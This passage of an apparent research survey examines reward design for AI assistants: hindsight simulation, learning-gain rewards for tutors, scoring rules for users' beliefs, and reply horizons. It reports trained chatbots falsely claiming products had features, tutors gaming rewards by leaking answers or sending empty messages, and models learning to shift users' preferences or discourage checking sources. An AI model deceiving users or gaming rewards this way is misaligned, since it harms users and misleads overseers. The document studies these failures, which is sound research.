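Let $w$ be the state of the world, such as which televisions really have 8K resolution. Let $m$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, which includes their beliefs and shapes what they do next. The user's utility is the sum of the rewards $r_t$ that they receive over the next $N$ steps,

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $\gamma < 1$ gives later rewards less weight. Write $EU(w,m)$ for the utility that a user in state of mind $m$ can expect if the world is $w$. The foresight value is the average of this quantity over what the user believes about the world:

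$$V_{\text{foresight}}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b(\cdot \mid m)}\big[EU(w,m)\big].$$

The hindsight value replaces the user's belief $b$ with that of a world model, a separate model that predicts how things turn out:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P_W}\big[EU(w,m)\big].$$

In the first formula, the user's state of mind affects both what they do and how well they expect it to go, while in the second it affects only what they do. The assistant can still change the user's decision under the second formula, but it can't make a bad decision look good by raising the user's hopes. This holds as long as the world model's prediction doesn't depend on what the assistant said, which a developer can ensure by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

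Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the user, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The assistant falsely tells the user that a set has 8K resolution, which raises their confidence that it is suitable from 40% to 95%, and they buy it. The foresight value is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$. If the world model puts the chance that the set is suitable at 40%, the hindsight value is $0.40 - 0.60 = -0.20$, so the assistant would have done better to let the user leave without buying.

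This argument holds even if the world model is inaccurate. If it wrongly estimated the chance at 70%, the hindsight value of the purchase would be +0.40 and training would favour a bad recommendation. But nothing the assistant told the user could have caused that error or made it larger. The method removes the incentive to distort the forecast, though it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes in it.

The hindsight formula also rewards good decisions that users make for bad reasons. If a false claim about one television leads a user to buy another that suits them perfectly, the assistant earns full credit. The formula therefore discourages a lie only when the lie leads to a worse outcome.

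### What the theorem assumes

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far into the future evaluators need to see. They assume that the reward at each step lies between a minimum $r_{\min}$ and a maximum $r_{\max}$, that later rewards are discounted, and that the two cases under comparison start from the same information. The evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences and chooses according to a version of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better case. If $\Delta R$ is the difference in reward between the two cases, the probability of choosing the first lies within

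$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\Delta R \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}\right)\right).$$

The error term shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows, so an evaluator with enough hindsight chooses almost as if they had seen everything. But getting enough hindsight can take a long time. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the error term is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. If each step were a week, the guarantee would become tight only after about a year.

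The theorem concerns the length of the hindsight and does not cover how accurate the simulated consequences are. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues also assume that users can accurately estimate the rewards they have received so far, that their preferences stay fixed, and that the assistant's words don't alter how the world responds to their actions. These assumptions are reasonable for choosing a television but less so for choosing a career, which may change what a person wants.

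### Shopping for a television

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) is built on this idea. A simulated customer talks to a shop's chatbot and decides what to buy, and the world model then generates the outcome. An evaluator who has seen the conversation and the outcome compares the visit with one to another shop. PPO or DPO then trains the chatbot on these comparisons in the usual way.

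In the main experiment, the chatbot saw a table with the price and eight features of three products. The customer had one absolute requirement and had to ask about the features. Llama 3.1 70B served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model, and it produced 10,000 training comparisons. Another group of chatbots learned from immediate feedback, given before the customer learned anything about the product.

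In one scenario, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claims that options A and C do. The one trained with hindsight tells the customer that none of them does. Liang and colleagues score the result by

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing,} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature,} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the product has it.} \end{cases}$$

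Any purchase in this shop scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0, so the honest answer allows the best possible result. But a customer who thinks they have found an 8K television is likely to end the conversation happier than one who has found nothing.

In a second scenario, options A and C both have 8K resolution and cost \$1,860 and \$1,438, respectively. Option B costs \$1,010, and its resolution is not specified. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely presents B as the cheapest 8K set, and the customer buys it. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommends C, which scores 1. Buying A would have scored $1438/1860 \approx 0.77$.

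As training on immediate feedback continued, the customers' satisfaction rose while their utility fell. The table gives the final averages for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate feedback, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
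| Hindsight, PPO, with the chatbot's own small model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

No purchase can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. They still gave the chatbot about 4.9 out of 5. The rating instructions reserved the lowest mark for misleading or incorrect information, but such instructions don't help when raters, like these customers, have no way to check what they were told.

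The last row supports the claim that the world model needn't be very good. Simulating outcomes with a 7-billion-parameter model instead of a 70-billion-parameter one reduced utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. But this task is easy for a world model, because the result of a purchase depends mainly on whether the product has one feature.

Hindsight training also reduced satisfaction, to about 3.8 out of 5 with PPO, so a developer who compared the chatbots by satisfaction alone would have chosen the harmful one. Utility improved greatly but was still modest. A chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would score 0 on utility, and the highest possible score depends on how many of the shops stock something suitable.

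Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. They also ran general tests of truthfulness on a model trained only on shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognize made-up answers, Llama 3 8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight. On this test, hindsight training mainly avoided the drop that immediate feedback caused.

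### The study with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used the version trained on immediate feedback and ten used the version trained with hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature, ask about the price or make their decision. After deciding, they rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

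| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly equal, although one served its users much worse. The first rating correlated significantly with utility among users of the other chatbot, but not among users of the one trained on immediate feedback. These results don't show how often approval and accuracy diverge outside this shop.

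The experiment isolates the timing of the evaluation well. Both chatbots came from the same base model, and their conversations were equally short. The main difference in their training was whether the evaluator judged the conversation before or after seeing its consequences. Liang and colleagues did not compare hindsight training with a method that rewards whole conversations, so they can't show which change helps more.

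Several features of the study made misleading advice easy to give and easy to detect afterwards. Participants chose from a short menu of actions, and the chatbot's replies had been generated in advance, so nobody could ask whether the chatbot was sure or look up the television on the manufacturer's website. The researchers assigned each person one requirement, which the product either met or didn't. No money was at stake, and the session took about five minutes, so the "hindsight" came within minutes of the advice. The 200 participants saw only ten scenarios, which limits how far the result extends even to other products.

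The simulated customers in the training data were checked on a similarly small sample. Liang and colleagues gave ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each, and the majority preferred the same shop as Llama in all ten. That is encouraging, but even if people and the model agreed on only 74% of all scenarios, they would still agree on all ten about one time in twenty.

It is also uncertain how much the results apply to today's assistants. The chatbots had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their preference training rewarded only the evaluator's satisfaction. Developers of large assistants often combine ratings with automatic checks of accuracy. These checks would probably reduce the reward for this kind of deception, but advice about a user's own life is hard to check automatically.

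### What the customer never learns

A customer who buys a product discovers its faults but usually learns nothing about the ones they didn't buy. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight and report a failure it can cause. A customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, at \$950 and \$770. Option C is cheaper still, but its description doesn't mention the racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot says that only option A qualifies. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and sees no reason to complain, although option B would have saved them \$180.

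The utility of this purchase is $770/950 \approx 0.81$, but the customer has no reason to give it less than a perfect rating. Partial hindsight can therefore reward a chatbot for withholding information about alternatives. The researchers also tried oracle hindsight, which gives the evaluator full information about the outcome, and it brought satisfaction and utility closer together. A simulation can supply this information, but real customers rarely have it.

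People who decide not to act learn even less. In the study, participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot had wrongly told them that no product was suitable, they would never have discovered the mistake. An assistant trained on such ratings might become too cautious, because users notice harm from bad recommendations more easily than benefits they missed.

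Outcomes can also mislead the people who experience them. Many minor infections clear up without treatment, so someone who takes a useless remedy may recover anyway and give the advice a high rating. Someone else may follow sound advice and have bad luck. Averaging ratings over many users reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make about what caused their recovery.

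### Ratings from everyday life

In a simulated shop, the outcome is immediately available. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to collect hindsight ratings from people's ordinary use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their browser extension, BITE, asks users to rate a conversation on a subject such as travel or shopping after it ends. When a user later opens an email on the same subject with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows them the old conversation and asks them to rate it again.

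Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of those 71 and fell in 32. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence. One of the colleagues then pointed out that the policy no longer existed.

The evidence for a general decline is weak. Trust was the only one of five ratings with a statistically significant change ($p = 0.045$), and if the five were independent, at least one would reach that level by chance about one time in five. Most of the recorded use was homework. An email is only a rough sign that the user has acted on the advice, and two weeks is too short for many decisions. Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't measure the outcomes, so they can't tell whether the second rating was more accurate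 or reflected hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. They used the ratings only to study how opinions change and didn't train a model on them.

Consequences that take weeks to appear are harder to connect to a conversation. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute ran a randomized trial with 2,302 people for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had received personal advice reported following it, but their well-being was no better or worse than the control group's.

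Good and bad advice may have cancelled out in that average. Even so, a person's well-being three weeks later depends on so much else that it would be a very noisy reward for a single conversation. Comparing large groups is more practical. In the same trial, people whose assistant had access to their personal details followed its advice more often and reported higher well-being than the others. A developer could use such a trial to choose between two versions of an assistant, though it wouldn't show which replies made the difference.

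Some effects may appear only after many conversations. The position paper *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training for immediate satisfaction neglects slow harms such as lost cognitive skills and weakened friendships. Rating any one conversation in hindsight would miss these harms, because no single conversation causes them.

Researchers can ask raters to consider the longer term instead of waiting to see how the advice turns out. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six replies to a person seeking advice, once by what that person would most want at that moment and once by what was most likely to help in the longer run. The second ranking may be wiser, but it is still a forecast. A reply that gives raters false confidence in a plan could rank high both times.

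### Training on real outcomes

Developers can already train forecasting models on delayed real events. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an agent estimates the probability of a future event, and the program fills in the reward once the result is known. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses a similar method and reports large improvements in accuracy and calibration (how well the stated probabilities match the frequency of events). Forecasting avoids the dishwasher problem because the event turns out the same way whatever the model predicted, so one result can score every possible forecast. Advice, however, changes what the user does, and only the consequences of the chosen action become visible. Forecasting could still help indirectly, since a model trained on real events might make a better world model for hindsight simulation.

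To compare different actions fairly, a developer would need to return to the moment of decision and try each one. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) does this for an agent that manages a simulated small business. The simulation returns to a particular morning and runs several policies from there with the same random events, so differences in profit come from the decisions rather than luck. No one can replay a user's career or illness, so to judge advice about them, a developer has to simulate the alternatives or compare groups of people who received different advice.

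## The case for rewarding what the user learns

A developer can test what someone has learned as soon as a conversation ends, whereas it may take years to find out whether a career choice was good. Some researchers therefore propose testing users before and after a conversation and rewarding the assistant for the improvement, or learning gain. The user can be a person or a simulated student.

Most of this work concerns mathematics tutoring, where problems have definite answers. Students' approval is also a poor guide to what they learn in this subject, because a student with homework to finish may prefer a tutor who does it for them.

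### Predicting the student's next answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, look one message ahead. At each point in a tutoring conversation they collect four candidate replies, one from a human tutor and three from language models. A separate model estimates the probability $y$ that the student will answer correctly after each reply. GPT-4o then gives the reply a grade $r$ between 0 and 1 for its teaching, which includes being accurate, giving useful hints and withholding the final answer. The reply's score is

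$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\, r,$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. Pairs of replies whose scores differ by more than 0.1 supply the winners and losers for DPO training of Llama 3.1 8B.

The predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% after the trained model's replies, compared with 45% after the human tutors' and 49% after GPT-4o's. The trained model's teaching grade was almost the same as GPT-4o's. However, the model that predicted the answers in this test had also supplied the training scores, so the increase mainly confirms that the training worked as designed. The conversations came from crowdworkers tutoring GPT-3.5 rather than real students.

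The target is also narrow. A tutor can almost guarantee a correct answer by asking a very easy question, such as what 2 + 3 is. The teaching grade discourages this, but neither part of the score measures whether the student could later solve the problem alone.

### Re-testing on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, let the tutor and a simulated student finish their conversation, which can last up to 16 turns. The student then attempts the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts is $p_{\text{post}}$. The tutor's reward is

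$$R = p_{\text{post}} - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{a judge rejects the tutoring}].$$

The judges are language models that check whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its help was appropriate.

The student can still read the tutor's messages during the test, so the easiest way to raise $p_{\text{post}}$ is to state the answer. Suppose the student answers correctly 90% of the time when told the answer and 60% of the time when guided. The tutor then earns a higher reward for telling whenever the penalty for doing so, $\lambda$, is below 0.3. The table shows the results of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different penalties.

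| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

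The tutor with no penalty produced the largest rise among the trained models, but much of that rise was probably copying. LearnLM almost never gave away a solution, and its students barely improved, perhaps because it withheld too much, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest. The developer has to choose a point between these extremes and can't use the solve rate to choose it, because that rate counts copied and understood answers equally. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on new problems would measure learning better, and that they haven't validated the method with real students.

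### A masked test on a new problem

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) change the test so that the student has to solve a variant of the original problem with different numbers or a different story. After a conversation about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, for example, the student has to find the sum for 34,034. During the test the program also replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)", so the student can reread only what it wrote itself. The masking imitates an effect found in education research, that people remember what they work out for themselves better than what they only read.

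The student, Llama 3.1 8B, attempts the variant 16 times before any tutoring, which gives $p_{\text{pre}}$, and 16 times after the conversation, which gives $p_{\text{post}}$. The normalized learning gain is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}} & \text{if } p_{\text{post}} > p_{\text{pre}}, \\[2ex] p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

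A student who goes from 25% to 55% correct gains 30 of the 75 points available, so the gain is $0.30/0.75 = 0.40$. A stronger student who goes from 70% to 82% has the same gain, because $0.12/0.30$ is also 0.40. A fall from 55% to 25% counts as −0.30. The estimate is rough with 16 attempts. If the first student's true success rate after the conversation is 55%, the standard error is about 12 points, or 0.17 in that student's gain.

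The reward also depends on two checks. Another language model reads the conversation and decides whether everything the tutor said was correct and whether the tutor gave away the solution. If the tutor fails either check, it receives −0.2 regardless of what the student learned. The tutor fails the second check even by naming the key method before the student has attempted anything, or by asking a question that already contains the key step. If the tutor passes both checks, the reward is the student's gain, reduced somewhat when the tutor's messages or hidden reasoning are too long.

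### Why the tutor kept giving answers

Macina and colleagues tested whether the masked test makes the second gate unnecessary by training a 4-billion-parameter tutor several times, leaving out one part of the method each time. The gate might be unnecessary because the student can't see a stated answer during the test, and that answer would be wrong for the new problem anyway. The last two columns show how often a separate model preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's at the same point in a conversation, for two collections of recorded conversations.

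| Training | Simulated gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to the teacher, MathDial | Preferred to the teacher, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |
| Tutor's messages visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% | 59% |

The four gains are practically equal, since each has a margin of error of about 0.04. Yet the tutor trained without gates handed over the solution twice as often as the one trained with the full method. Macina and colleagues' explanation is that the masked test removes the benefit of handing over the solution but doesn't penalize it, so training doesn't push the tutor to stop. The habit can be strong even before training, as with Qwen3-14B, one of their untrained models, which handed over the solution in 98% of conversations.

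The simulated student also improved a good deal without being taught. Two other tutors gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations, and their students still gained 0.13 and 0.14. During development, some tutors learned to exploit the reward by telling the student the answer and asking it to repeat it, which put the tutor's content in a message that the mask leaves visible. Others wrote messages with no content and were rewarded for progress the student made alone. The final version of the correctness gate blocks both exploits.

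This ablation used one model size and one training run per row. The last row is especially hard to interpret because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages were empty, and an empty message can't give anything away. The Eedi column also shows no benefit from the gates. But the result for handing over solutions is large, and it weakens the main argument for this kind of reward. A developer who measures learning hopes to avoid relying on someone's opinion of the conversation, but here the measured gain barely distinguished teaching from giving away the solution, so a judge's opinion was still needed. *PEARL* (2026) relies entirely on such opinions and trains a tutor on a judge's scores for several qualities of the finished conversation.

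### What training added and removed

Macina and colleagues then classified what their 27-billion-parameter tutor did in 100 tutoring situations with a student model that it hadn't met in training.

| Share of the tutor's moves | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify something | 9.0% | 21.8% |
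| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In one of these conversations, a student has to say which of two sequences is arithmetic, one that adds two each time or one that doubles. The untrained model explains the difference itself and tells the student which option to check. The trained tutor asks the student what the difference is. The gates account for the decline in explaining and supplying answers, but nothing in the reward refers to justification. The reward favours anything that gets the student to write down reasoning useful for the next problem. The tutor's instructions also said the student should do the thinking, so the reward was not the only influence.

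The rate of asking the student to work independently fell to 0%. Good teachers gradually withdraw support as a student improves, which helps the student over a series of problems. In training, each episode ended after one problem, so withdrawing support could never be rewarded. Single-reply training can undervalue a clarifying question for the same reason. These episodes were longer than a single reply, but still too short to reward this part of teaching. A developer could extend them to a whole course, but simulations would take longer and credit assignment would be harder.

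Good instructions can give a strong model much of the same improvement. On a measure of how rigorously the tutor pushes the student, the trained model scored 0.44 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.48. When both were told what the test rewards, the trained model rose to 0.67 and Claude to 0.92.

### Tests with real learners

Neither Macina and colleagues nor the two earlier tutoring studies tested real learners. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by training the simulated student on records of real ones. The tutor explains a mistake that a real chess player made, the simulated player chooses a new move in the same position, and a chess program measures how much better the move is. Eight competitive players judged 90.5% of the explanations free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% before the tutor was trained this way and 71.6% when GPT-5.4 had played the student.

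The better tutor's reward also included scores for its teaching style and for describing the board correctly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated student. Raters judged the explanations, but the study didn't measure whether anyone who read them played better. The simulated player also sees the tutor's words when it chooses again, so the tutor again has an incentive to name the right move.

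*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), a study with real students, shows why learning gains are hard to measure. The researchers trained a small model to choose among 20 sets of teaching instructions for a tutoring service used by Dutch high-school students. Exercises after each conversation could have measured learning, but students often skipped them, so the researchers instead trained the model on a language model's score for 14 features of the conversation, such as whether the student showed understanding.

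In simulation, the trained system scored 0.694 and the service's usual instructions scored 0.647. In the live test, which covered 656 conversations with 359 students, the trained system scored 0.565 and the usual instructions scored 0.569. When the system always used the instructions it considered best, 19.1% of conversations led to practice exercises, compared with 19.6% with the usual instructions. When it sometimes tried other instructions, 28.1% did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

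### Scoring beliefs about facts

Outside school, people often leave a conversation with new beliefs rather than new skills. A developer can ask how confident a user is in a claim before and after the conversation, and compare both answers with the truth. Let $v$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the user's confidence before and after. A reward based on squared error, also called the Brier score, is

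$$R = (b_0 - v)^2 - (b_1 - v)^2.$$

If a user's confidence in a true claim rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.04 and the assistant earns 0.32. If the claim is false, the same change raises the error from 0.16 to 0.64 and the assistant loses 0.48.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. If the available evidence makes a claim 70% likely, a user who leaves with 70% confidence has an expected squared error of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$, and a user who leaves certain of the claim has an expected error of 0.30. The assistant therefore gets a higher reward by conveying the doubt. A simpler reward, the confidence that the user places in whatever turns out to be true, would train the assistant to make people overconfident, because it averages 0.58 for the user with 70% confidence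 and 0.70 for the certain one.

Wan and colleagues' logarithmic bonus for learning about the user is also based on a proper scoring rule, but it scores the assistant's beliefs rather than the user's. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) likewise rewards a model's own forecasts and finds that they become more accurate. An assistant with an accurate forecast can still leave the user with a wrong one, for example by stating its best guess without saying how uncertain it is.

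Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model using a reward based on the accuracy of a reader's beliefs. The model writes a paragraph about a topic without knowing which question will follow. A reader uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct one. If the model is unsure but states one answer as certain, it risks a very large penalty. If it writes that one answer is 60% likely and names two alternatives, the reader can assign probabilities to match.

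To give the model a start, Band and colleagues had it write many paragraphs on each topic, then had another model summarize them and express confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared. They then trained Llama 2 7B with the reward, using a small model as the reader. Human readers made better-calibrated forecasts from its paragraphs than from those of a model trained for factual accuracy alone, and their answers were at least as accurate. In tests with simulated readers, calibration also improved on science questions, biomedical questions and biographies.

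The method deals with single texts, so the model can't find out what a reader already believes. Readers were told to ignore what they knew about the answer, which avoids the harder problem of correcting a mistaken belief. The study also shows that rewarding a model for the user's beliefs doesn't require long conversations, since a developer can score a reader's beliefs after one reply or after twenty.

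### Conversations that made beliefs more accurate

Several experiments suggest that conversations with AI can improve users' understanding, which gives training real gains to reward. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied 2,193 American adults who had described a conspiracy theory they believed. In the second of two experiments, people who discussed their theory with GPT-5.2 lowered their confidence in it from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale. Confidence fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to the model about something unrelated. A lower rating is more accurate only if the theory is false, which is likely for most of the theories people named but not certain for all.

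The first experiment, with GPT-4, varied the instructions and the way the conversation was presented.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard: the model tries to persuade with evidence | 10.9 |
| The model only informs | 11.6 |
| The model keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know in advance that it will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| The model persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

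Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points. Evidence therefore accounted for most of the effect, and the model didn't need to aim at persuasion. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's stated reasons, without further dialogue, lowered confidence by 11.8 points, about 79% of the full conversation's effect.

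Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested one-off messages with 1,265 people in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*. Participants rated political statements on a five-point scale, read three responses and could then change their rating. When all three responses came from other participants, ratings moved 0.10 points towards the truth. When one came from a language model that adapted its argument to the reader, they moved 0.35 points. People in the second group were also more likely to feel better informed. The program had supplied the model with the correct answer for each statement, so the result depends on those answers being reliable. The same system could spread errors if someone supplied false answers.

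Conversations can also correct beliefs about other people. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 participants spent ten minutes putting questions about environmental policy to a chatbot that represented their political opponents. Their estimates of what those opponents think became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. Democrats, who started with larger misperceptions, improved more than Republicans.

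In all three studies the researchers gave instructions to existing models and measured the change in belief, but didn't use that change as a training reward. Training on it might increase these effects, or it might produce models that raise the score in ways that teach people less.

### Objections and replies

A reward for learning needs an answer key. If the key wrongly lists a true claim as false, an assistant that raises a user's confidence in that claim from 0.4 to 0.8 loses 0.48 when it should have gained 0.32, and training will teach it to spread the error. Many questions that people bring to an assistant, such as whether to leave a job, have no key. Defenders can reply that training needs only some questions with known answers, if the habits it teaches carry over to others. The results on biographies and biomedical questions support this for the habit of stating confidence, but they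 don't show that it would hold for personal advice, where the case for hindsight ratings is stronger.

Another concern is that an assistant will teach only what the test covers. The tutor that stopped assigning independent work is an example. An assistant could also correct one belief while leaving the user with a false impression of something nobody tests. Hiding the test from the assistant helps. Band's model doesn't see the question and Macina's tutor doesn't see the new problem, so neither can prepare the user for one specific item. A broader or later test would cover more, but users might not take it, since the Dutch students often skipped even the exercises that followed their conversations.

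Persuasion can also be mistaken for understanding. In the experiment with conspiracy theories, the model still lowered confidence by 3.8 points when it used no evidence. For a false theory and a user who starts at 80.5%, that fall would score about 0.06 under the squared-error rule, compared with 0.16 for the standard conversation, which used evidence. So the rule still rewards a change of mind that comes with no new reason. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) shows how similar training for persuasion and training for understanding can look. It rewards a persuader at each turn for shifting a simulated listener's attitudes, and again at the end if the listener accepts its request. Neither reward depends on whether the persuader's statements are true.

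A scoring rule depends on the truth, so an assistant can't earn reward by making a user more confident in a false claim. To check for understanding as well, a developer could ask the user to explain the claim or apply it to a new case, as the mathematics variants do. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) offers a further check, the agent score difference, which uses a judge's stated probabilities to compare the reward an AI agent gets for arguing for the true answer with the reward for arguing for the false one. If an assistant could convince people equally well of either answer, their new confidence would reflect its skill at arguing rather than the evidence. This check depends on judges reporting what they really think, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) gives human judges a reason to do so by scoring them with a proper scoring rule.

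Finally, many users want an answer rather than a lesson. Someone who asks an assistant to convert a recipe to metric units probably doesn't want to practise the conversion, and guiding questions would waste their time. Using a tutoring reward only for people who want to learn would avoid this, but even they sometimes need direct correction. Yang and colleagues include it among the kinds of help their simulated students receive, because it suits a learner who is stuck or keeps failing. The gate against handing over solutions would penalize some of these corrections.

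The conflict is greater for skills than for facts. A student who copies a solution may be unable to solve the next problem, whereas reading a correct, well-supported statement may be enough to learn a fact. An assistant rewarded for users' accurate beliefs can therefore answer directly, as long as it also conveys how certain the answer is.

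## The case for rewarding only the next reply

An assistant can earn higher ratings later in a conversation by serving the user better or by making the user easier to please. Most of the proposals so far let the reward depend on what the user later says, does or believes, so they can reward either behaviour. Some trained models have already learned to influence users, such as the teacher that pushed every student towards hands-on lessons and the car dealer that got customers to pay more.

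Critics of long horizons want to reward only the next reply. If later events don't affect a reply's score, training doesn't reward the model for influencing the person who will rate its later replies.

### A reply that lowers the user's standards

Suppose a user writing a report asks an assistant for sales figures and then for cost figures. If the assistant supplies the figures with their sources, the user checks the sources and rates each reply 0.7. If the assistant adds to its first reply that checking sources is a waste of time, the user finds this slightly off-putting and rates that reply 0.6. But they stop checking, and they rate the next reply 0.9 although it is no better than before.

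| First reply | Rating now | Rating of the next reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures with sources | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| The same, plus advice not to check them | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

On a horizon of one reply, training favours the plain answer. On a horizon of two, it favours the advice not to check. In general, if a change in the user costs $c$ now and adds $g$ to every later rating, it pays over $H$ replies whenever

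$$(H-1)\,g > c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad H > 1 + \frac{c}{g}.$$

Here $c = 0.1$ and $g = 0.2$, so the gain exceeds the loss after two replies. If the change added only 0.01 to each later rating, the total gain would still exceed the loss from the twelfth reply on.

A clarifying question, like an attempt to lower the user's standards, lowers the current rating and raises later ones. An objective that only adds up ratings treats the two alike, and a horizon of one reply removes the incentive for both. Anyone who wants a short horizon therefore needs another way to reward useful questions.

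### Preferences that an assistant can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a Markov decision process in which the user's preferences can change. Write $\theta_t$ for the user's state of mind at step $t$ and $R_{\theta_t}$ for how they judge things in that state. Adding up the user's ratings as they come in means maximizing

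$$R_{\theta_1}(s_1, y_1) + R_{\theta_2}(s_2, y_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_H, y_H),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $y_t$ the assistant's reply. Each reply can change both the situation and the user's state of mind at later steps.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. The total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three, so the system converts Bob if its horizon is at least three steps. They also prove a general result for users who have two possible sets of preferences and can't change back. If the user's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than the best the system could achieve without it, every optimal policy changes the user when the horizon is long enough.

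A short horizon can also cause harm. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that changing the horizon can't remove every incentive to influence people.

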